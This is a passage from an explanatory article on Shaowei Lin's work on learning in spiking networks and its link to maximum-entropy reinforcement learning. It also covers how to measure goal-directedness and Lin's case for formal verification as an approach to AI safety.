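- **Online learning.** Each memory state may depend only on past observations and past memory.
- **Limited memory.** Each memory state may depend only on the latest observation and the latest memory state.

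Each setting allows a subset of the choices in the one before, so its optimum cannot be better. Lin calls the differences between successive optima the cost of online learning and the cost of limited memory. In his 2023 slides he writes the inequalities between the optima as strict, but the differences can be zero. If all tosses are independent, remembering past tosses does not help, and the three optima are equal. In 2021 he also considered a cost of limited sensing, for networks that observe only part of the environment.

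In all these settings the network is passive, meaning its memory does not affect the environment. Lin acknowledges that a full account of biological intelligence would have to drop this assumption.

### EM and em

One way to minimize the bound is the EM (expectation-maximization) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin published in 1977. It alternates between two steps. The E-step sets the memory distribution to $p_\theta(Z|X)$, the generative model's distribution over the memory given the observations. The M-step then improves $p_\theta$ while holding the memory distribution fixed.

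The E-step requires Bayes' rule, which generally means summing over all possible memory states. A hundred on-or-off neurons have about $10^{30}$ joint states. The mathematician Shun-ichi Amari's em algorithm (written in lower case) instead gives the memory model its own parameters and optimizes them. Lin considers it "biologically more plausible because Bayesian inversion is hard".

That is a good argument against exact EM in a brain, but only weak evidence for em, which has drawbacks too. It requires a second set of parameters, and if the memory model cannot represent $p_\theta(Z|X)$, a gap remains in the bound.

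### The online algorithm

Lin turns em into an online procedure in which both models take a small step after every observation. In the December 2023 version, each round has six steps:

1. Observe the next state of the environment, $X_{n+1}$.
2. Draw the next memory state $Z_{n+1}$ from $q_\mu(Z_{n+1}|Z_n,X_n)$.
3. Update the generative model: $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(Z_{n+1},X_{n+1}|Z_n,X_n)$.
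4. Update the momentum: $\alpha\leftarrow\tau\alpha+\nabla_\mu\log q_\mu(Z_{n+1}|Z_n,X_n)$.
5. Compute the surprise: $\gamma=\xi(X_{n+1}|X_n)+\log\dfrac{q_\mu(Z_{n+1}|Z_n,X_n)}{p_\theta(Z_{n+1},X_{n+1}|Z_n,X_n)}$.
6. Update the memory model: $\mu\leftarrow\mu-\eta\,\alpha\,\gamma$.

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ is a discount factor below one, and $\xi$ is an estimate of the observation's true log-probability, which the network has no access to.

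Step 3 raises the probability that the generative model gives to what has just happened. The gradient of the relative information with respect to $\theta$ is minus the expected value of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. Lin omits this minus sign from the gradient in his slides, but the update rule is correct.

The memory model is harder to train because a change in $\mu$ also changes which states the network will visit later. In *Biased stochastic approximation with mutable processes* (2021), Lin differentiates the relative information with the product rule, which gives two terms. One averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. The other contains the derivative of the stationary distribution, for which he uses a formula from Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett's work on reinforcement learning. The result is the average product of the current surprise and the sum of all the gradients of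 $\log q_\mu$ so far. The momentum $\alpha$ is a running, discounted version of that sum.

Steps 4 to 6 are therefore a policy gradient, a method that makes choices more or less likely depending on what follows them. The policy is $q_\mu$ and each choice is a new memory state. Lin describes the method as reinforcement learning with "surprise as reward", but the minus sign in step 6 means surprise acts as a penalty.

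For example, suppose a one-bit memory stores a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu})$, and $\mu$ starts at 0. The network stores a 1, so the new gradient is 0.5. If the old momentum was 0.2 and $\tau=0.9$, the new momentum is 0.68. Suppose the generative model gave the stored bit a probability of 1/2 and the observation a probability of 1/5, and let $\xi=\log\frac12$. The surprise is then 0.916, and with $\eta=0.01$ the parameter $\mu$ falls by 0.0062, which makes storing a 1 slightly less likely. If the model had given the observation a probability of 4/5, the surprise would have been −0.470 and $\mu$ would have risen by 0.0032.

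Lin allows $\xi$ to be a constant, arguing that it only scales the update and does not change its direction. This is true on average but can be false for a single update. With $\xi=-2$, for example, the surprise of 0.916 becomes −0.391, which reverses the step. Such effects cancel over time because the memory does not affect the environment, so a quantity that depends only on the observations is uncorrelated with the momentum. A poor estimate of $\xi$ therefore adds noise but no systematic error. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a term a baseline.

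The surprise also has two parts. The part about memory, $\log(q_\mu/p_\theta)$ for $Z_{n+1}$, moves the memory model towards the generative model's predictions, which Lin calls exploitation. The part about the environment favours memory states that helped to predict the next observation, which he calls exploration. The two parts can conflict early in training, because the generative model is still poor and copying it may lead to useless memories.

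### The rule for synapses

In continuous time, the same steps become a rule for changing synapses. Lin uses a simplified neuron $j$ with firing rate

$$\rho_j=\rho_0\exp(\beta u_j),\qquad u_j=u_0+\sum_i w_{ij}c_{ij}.$$

The potential $u_j$ depends on the weights $w_{ij}$ of the synapses from other neurons $i$ and on $c_{ij}$, the number of spikes from $i$ since $j$ last fired, capped at a fixed maximum. Each counted spike multiplies $j$'s firing rate by $e^{\beta w_{ij}}$, so with $\beta=1$ a weight of about 0.69 doubles the rate.

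The generative weights change in two ways. Between spikes of neuron $j$, they decay steadily,

$$\frac{dw_{ij}}{dt}=-\eta\,\beta\,\rho^p_j\,c_{ij},$$

and whenever $j$ fires they jump up by $\eta\beta c_{ij}$. Both parts follow from the log-likelihood. A spike contributes $\log\rho^p_j$, whose derivative is $\beta c_{ij}$, while each second of silence contributes $-\rho^p_j$, whose derivative is $-\beta\rho^p_jc_{ij}$.

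Let $\eta=0.01$ and $\beta=1$, and hold the count at 2 for simplicity, although in the model every spike of $j$ would reset it. If the neuron fires 10 times a second and the modelled rate is 5, the jumps add $10\times0.01\times2=0.2$ a second to the weight and the decay removes $0.01\times5\times2=0.1$, so the weight grows by 0.1 a second at first. Growth slows as the modelled rate rises and stops when that rate reaches 10, after a total increase of 0.35.

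When the data include the spikes of every neuron, the log-likelihood is a concave function of these weights, so the rule cannot get stuck at an inferior local optimum. This guarantee does not hold when the network has memory neurons, because training then also changes the spikes to be predicted.

The memory neurons fire at rates set by a second network, which has the same neurons but different synapses. Lin credits this idea to Danilo Rezende and Wulfram Gerstner, who published it in 2014. Each neuron has two potentials, $u^q_j$ and $u^p_j$. When neuron $j$ fires, the surprise is $\beta(u^q_j-u^p_j)$, and between spikes surprise accumulates at a rate of $\sum_j(\rho^p_j-\rho^q_j)$. Lin expects the memory weights to approach the generative weights by the end of training, but he thinks forcing them to be equal from the start could prevent useful exploration.

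His slide on this part of the rule is ambiguous. On a literal reading, a spike changes only the memory weights into the neuron that fired, and a spike in the environment, however unexpected, changes none when it occurs. But the discrete algorithm has a single surprise for the whole network, which should change every memory weight in proportion to that weight's momentum.

### Plasticity and dopamine

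In spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which Bi and Poo observed in 1998, a synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens if it fires shortly after. Many models use this as their learning rule. In the abstract of his December 2023 talk, Lin instead calls STDP "a consequence of this algorithm, rather than its basis", but in the slides he presents this as a conjecture.

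The generative rule does change the weight in the right direction. If the sender fires first, the count is 1 when the receiver fires, and the weight jumps. If the receiver fires first, the sender's spike arrives after the reset, and the weight only decays until the receiver fires again.

The timing fits less well with experiments, where the effect fades as the interval between spikes grows over tens of milliseconds. In Lin's rule, with a modelled rate of 5 a second, a delay of 20 milliseconds reduces the strengthening by only 10%. The weakening does not depend directly on how long the receiver fired before the sender. Lin suggests letting the spike counts decay with time, which would make the strengthening fade, but it is not obvious that this would also make the weakening fit the experiments.

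Lin's claims about other biological effects became more cautious during 2023. In June, he wrote that the method "explains the triplet rule", a version of STDP based on groups of three spikes, and that surprise "seems to explain" how dopamine modulates learning. In December, he called both claims conjectures. The dopamine idea has some appeal because the surprise is one number that the whole network could receive as a chemical signal. Rezende and Gerstner had already proposed that neuromodulators carry such a signal. However, neuroscientists usually link dopamine to errors in predicting reward, while the surprise in Lin's method also responds to events that bring no reward.

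### Convergence and tests

At the start of the spiking posts, Lin promised an algorithm that "provably converges". In March 2021 he derived the gradients but left convergence to a later post, which he dated 1 June 2021. In his September 2021 slides, he stated that convergence requires a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The March algorithm had no discount, so its momentum was a growing sum of random terms. After 10,000 steps, such a sum is typically about a hundred times as large as a single term.

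Lin's proof relies on *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme* (Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019), which analyses learning by small random steps when the steps have a systematic error and the objective is not convex. Such results show that the gradient eventually becomes small, up to an error that depends on the bias, but they do not show that the algorithm finds the best parameters.

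The discount introduces a bias. With $\tau=0.9$, a memory choice made 20 steps ago has 12% of its original weight in the momentum, and one made 100 steps ago has 0.003%. A network with this discount would hardly learn to store information that becomes useful only after 100 steps. A discount closer to 1 would help, but it would make the updates noisier.

The theory also assumes that the environment and memory together form a Markov process with a unique stationary distribution. An animal that moves to a new habitat, or a network whose users change their habits, would violate the stationarity assumption.

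There is little evidence on how well the algorithm works in practice, and it is unknown whether it can train even a small network to use its memory. Lin's December 2023 slides contain a discrete-time version of the network for simulation on graphics processors, but no simulation results. He describes the work as joint with Tenzin Chan, Chris Hillar and Sarah Marzen, and the four do not appear to have published a paper on it.

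## Actions, rewards and what they say about agents

Lin's learning rule lets a network choose what to remember, but those choices never affect the environment. In his 2025 paper with Ruimin He, revised in September 2026, actions change the environment and rewards indicate which are worth taking. Lin and He show that choosing actions to gain reward is nearly the same problem as minimizing a relative information.

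### Actions in a race

An action-driven process has a finite set of actions, each with its own random clock. A clock's rate may depend on the current state and the time since the last action. When the first clock goes off, its action moves the process to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and every clock restarts. So if an action's timing depends on how long its clock ran before a restart, the state must include that time.

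In a spiking network, each neuron's spike is one such action, and the decay of the potentials between spikes changes the rates. He and Lin say that this construction is usually called a generalized semi-Markov process, and they cite a 1962 paper by Klaus Matthes.

Take two actions with rates of 3 and 1 per second. The probability that neither has arrived by time $t$ is $e^{-3t}e^{-t}=e^{-4t}$, so the probability density for the faster action to arrive first, at time $t$, is

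$$3e^{-4t}=4e^{-4t}\times\tfrac34.$$

The right-hand side describes a different procedure that gives the same process. The agent waits for a single clock with rate 4 to ring, then chooses the faster action with probability 3/4. If the rates vary over time, the choice depends on their values when the clock rings. Conversely, multiplying a total rate by the choice probabilities gives a separate rate for each action.

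This second description connects the model to the Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. At each discrete step, an agent sees a state and picks an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. The new state's probabilities depend only on the old state and the action. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Apart from the rewards, an action-driven process is a Markov decision process whose policy draws a waiting time and then an action. Conversely, a Markov decision process is an action-driven process with unrecorded waiting times. He and Lin recommend their version for systems whose many parts act concurrently in continuous time.

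### From relative information to rewards

The main result compares two processes in the same environment. The true process $q$ acts at a constant rate $\rho$ and picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a|s)$. In the model process $p$, the actions compete to occur first. Each arrives at rate $e^{r(a,s)}$, where $r(a,s)$ is its reward, so an action with zero reward arrives once per second on average. The total rate in state $s$ is $\Lambda(s)=\sum_a e^{r(a,s)}$.

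The rewards fix the model, and the minimization changes the policy, which is part of the true process. Statisticians usually do the reverse and adjust the model to fit the truth. The environment responds to actions the same way in the model and the true process, so its terms in the chain rule vanish. Each step then contributes one term for the waiting time and one for the action.

The true waiting time has density $\rho e^{-\rho w}$ and the model's has density $\Lambda e^{-\Lambda w}$. The true mean is $1/\rho$, so the relative information of the waiting time is

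$$\log\frac{\rho}{\Lambda(s)}-1+\frac{\Lambda(s)}{\rho}.$$

The model picks action $a$ with probability $e^{r(a,s)}/\Lambda(s)$. The action therefore contributes

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\frac{\pi(a|s)\,\Lambda(s)}{e^{r(a,s)}}=-E[r]-H(\pi)+\log\Lambda(s),$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy in that state. When we add the two terms, $\log\Lambda(s)$ cancels. Averaging over the states that the process visits gives, per step,

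$$-E[r]-H(\pi)+\frac{E[\Lambda(s)]}{\rho}+\log\rho-1.$$

The policy does not affect $\log\rho-1$. If $\rho$ is much larger than every $\Lambda(s)$, the third term is small, and minimizing the sum approximately maximizes $E[r]+H(\pi)$. This is the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy with high reward and high randomness. The entropy has a plus sign, as in the revised paper, because $H(\pi)$ is the average of $-\log\pi$.

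Suppose an agent takes a single step and chooses between two actions with rewards $\log3$ and 0. Their rates are 3 and 1, and the policy that maximizes expected reward plus entropy picks them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. The maximum is $\log4$, or 1.386. Always taking the better action would give only 1.099, and choosing by a fair coin toss would give 1.242.

### Why the waiting times matter

The result fails without the waiting times. The action term on its own is zero whenever the policy picks actions in proportion to $e^r$. A process that minimized only this term would choose actions only by their immediate reward, and would never take a small loss now for a large gain later. The waiting-time term supplies the $-\log\Lambda(s)$ that corrects this.

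Lin had described a similar contrast in *Likelihood, greed and temperature in sequence learning* (2022), where transitions have energies and low energy corresponds to high reward. In his example, a system goes from A to D through either B or C:

| Route | First step | Second step | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through B | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Through C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

At low temperature, where the system strongly favours low energies, the discrete-time model takes the next step with the lowest energy and ends up on a path with higher total energy. In the continuous-time model, the most probable paths have the lowest total energy, so the system goes through C. Lin illustrated the problem with greedy choices using a small text generator by Andrej Karpathy, trained on Paul Graham's essays. When it always chose the most likely next character, it repeated one phrase about startups over and over.

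In 2022 Lin also suggested that nature might prefer whole paths with low energy because high-energy steps take a long time, and a system that avoids them can try many solutions quickly. That speed may be an advantage for trial and error, but the 2025 result does not include it, because the true process acts at rate $\rho$ whatever its policy.

### What happens when the rate is too low

The abstract of the 2025 paper calls the two problems equivalent, but in the derivation they are equivalent only in the limit of large $\rho$. In the revision, He and Lin acknowledge that the term $E[\Lambda(s)]/\rho$ depends on the policy, through the states the policy reaches, and works against the aim of collecting reward.

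With one step left, a state is worth $\log\Lambda-\Lambda/\rho$ under the best available policy, apart from constants. This value rises with $\Lambda$ until $\Lambda=\rho$ and then falls, so past that point better options make a state less attractive.

For example, let the process begin with a choice between two actions, both with reward 0. One leads to a rich state, where the next two actions have rewards $\log3$ and 0, so $\Lambda=4$. The other leads to a plain state, where both rewards are 0 and $\Lambda=2$. The best first choice depends on $\rho$:

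| $\rho$ | Value of the rich state | Value of the plain state | Probability of choosing the rich state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.61 | −1.31 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.35 | 0.67 | 66.2% |
| Limit of large $\rho$ | 1.39 | 0.69 | 66.7% |

At $\rho=1$ the process mostly avoids the rich state. The preference reverses at about $\rho=2.9$, and at $\rho=100$ the extra term has little effect.

How large $\rho$ must be depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying both rewards in the rich state by 5, which makes the policy greedier, changes the rates there from 3 and 1 to 243 and 1, so $\rho = 100$ is too low. Subtracting a constant from every reward allows a smaller $\rho$, because it divides every $\Lambda$ by the same factor. Such a shift doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed number of steps, but here it does unless $\rho$ is already very large.

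The point at which the agent starts avoiding rich states depends on the arbitrary zero of the reward scale and on the number of actions, so it would be a mistake to read this avoidance as built-in moderation, and thus as a safety feature. A hundred actions with reward 0 give $\Lambda=100$, the same as one action with reward 4.6. He and Lin treat the term as a bias to suppress.

### Control as inference

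The link between rewards and relative information predates the 2025 paper. He and Lin start from Levine's 2018 tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, which derives the same objective in discrete time. Levine attaches to each step a yes-or-no "optimality variable", which is "yes" with probability $e^r$, and then asks which actions are probable given that every variable is "yes". The rewards must not be positive, because a probability cannot exceed one, but subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this.

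If the environment is deterministic, conditioning on success gives exactly the maximum entropy policy. If the environment is random, it also makes good luck look more probable than it is. Suppose a safe action leads to a state worth 2 and a gamble leads with equal probability to a state worth 3 or one worth −100. Under exact inference, the gamble's value is $\log(\frac12e^3+\frac12e^{-100})\approx2.31$, which is higher than the safe action's 2, although the gamble's expected value is −48.5. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy vary. He and Lin build in the same restriction.

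He and Lin emphasize that they do not need the optimality variables. Levine does not strictly need them either, since he points out that one can drop them and give each state-action pair a weight of $e^r$, a formulation he credits to Brian Ziebart's 2010 work. These weights do not by themselves form a probability distribution. He and Lin's model is an ordinary process that one could simulate forwards, without normalizing weights or conditioning on success. This makes their model clearer, but it requires the extra term in $\rho$.

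The practical benefit of the new formulation is less clear. The paper contains no experiments or new learning algorithm, and it leaves learning in spiking networks to future work. Levine already describes methods that optimize the limiting objective, including a policy gradient that subtracts the log-probability of each action from its reward. The negative of that difference, $\log\pi-r$, plays the same role as surprise in Lin's rule for memory. But nobody has yet combined the two theories, and the 2025 policy doesn't need a memory because it takes the whole state as input.

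### Does the model identify goals?

A goal in this model is a reward function that the modeller supplies. The paper does not explain how a system could come to have one, and the mathematics does not distinguish systems with goals from systems without them. Any process whose actions have positive rates fits the model if we define the reward as the logarithm of the rate. In Lin's simplified neuron, for instance, the firing rate is an exponential function of the potential, which measures how strongly other neurons are driving it. The "reward" for a spike is then just the potential times a constant, plus another constant.

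The objection also applies to policies. If a policy $\pi$ gives every action a positive probability and the reward is $r(a,s)=\log\pi(a|s)$, then $\Lambda(s)=1$ in every state, so no state is better than any other, and $\pi$ is exactly optimal for every value of $\rho$. For example, a fair die is an optimal agent in this sense, with a reward of $-\log6$ for each face.

Even when a system plainly pursues something, its behaviour may not reveal what. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control as inference uses one model both to find the best policy for given rewards and to recover rewards from observed behaviour. The second problem has many solutions. With a very large $\rho$, the process in the table chooses the rich state two times in three because of the rewards it will find there. If we instead define all rewards as the logarithms of its choice probabilities,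 it behaves identically, but its preference now comes only from the reward for the first action, and it gains nothing from what comes later.

An experimenter could tell the two kinds of process apart by swapping the destinations of the two first actions. Only a process of the first kind would then switch its preference. So evidence about goals has to come from changes to the environment or from assumptions about which rewards are plausible. The 2025 model provides neither. It also does not define a boundary between agent and environment, since all the neurons of a network compete in the same race and one could treat each neuron, or the whole network, as the agent.

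*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses the same maximum entropy idea to address the question directly. For a given utility function, it finds the most random policy that reaches each attainable level of expected utility. A system's score is how much better the best of these policies predicts its behaviour than a uniform guess does. A fair die scores zero for every utility function. A coin that lands heads three times in four scores 0.131 nats out of a possible 0.693 if the utility function favours heads.

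This is a better test than asking whether some reward fits, because pure randomness scores zero. However, a loaded coin still scores as slightly goal-directed, and a policy that does as badly as possible can score as high as one that does as well as possible. The result also depends on which utility functions the researcher tries.

### Lin on AI safety

He and Lin do not discuss AI safety, so any consequences for the goals of AI systems are inferences from their mathematics. Lin's statements on safety come from his work on program synthesis.

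Lin does not explain the motto "Inference without alignment is broke or brute" in the slides of his 2023 summit talk. The best clue is a slide where he labels program synthesis "inference with alignment" and lists special-purpose languages for language models and tools for proof assistants. He probably means that a search for programs needs a formal structure to guide it, and that without one it either fails or relies on brute computing power. If so, the motto has little to do with human values.

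His 2024 talks are more explicit. The abstract of *Formal AI-assisted code specification and synthesis* (2024), a seminar he gave in May, calls formal verification "our best bet" for protecting sociotechnical systems, especially against human or AI-assisted attacks. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Lin was then working on a roadmap with Topos and Atlas Computing. He preferred making code correct by construction to the usual practice of generating it token by token.

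In September, Lin (2024) added an economic argument in *Safety by Shared Synthesis*. He argued that verification has been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts of infrastructure, and that AI could make it widespread "in years not decades". He expected this to shift the balance in computer security strongly towards defenders. He uses "shared synthesis" to mean that people collaborate to produce specifications, programs and proofs.

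Some evidence supports the case. Tegmark, in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that language models could produce verified code for 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from the 2025 benchmark that Lin co-wrote, and newer models probably do better. Tegmark also conjectures that people can extract a larger share of a network's knowledge when the network is more intelligent, which might make superintelligent AI easier to control. Lin makes no such claim in the two abstracts, which concern attacks on software and infrastructure and do not address what an AI system itself might want.

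Some safety researchers are sceptical of the larger promises made for formal verification. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likes the method and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers "substantially over-claim". One limit is that a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, which may leave out something that matters. Lin's plan includes writing specifications, but that is much easier for a messaging protocol than for an agent that acts in the open world.
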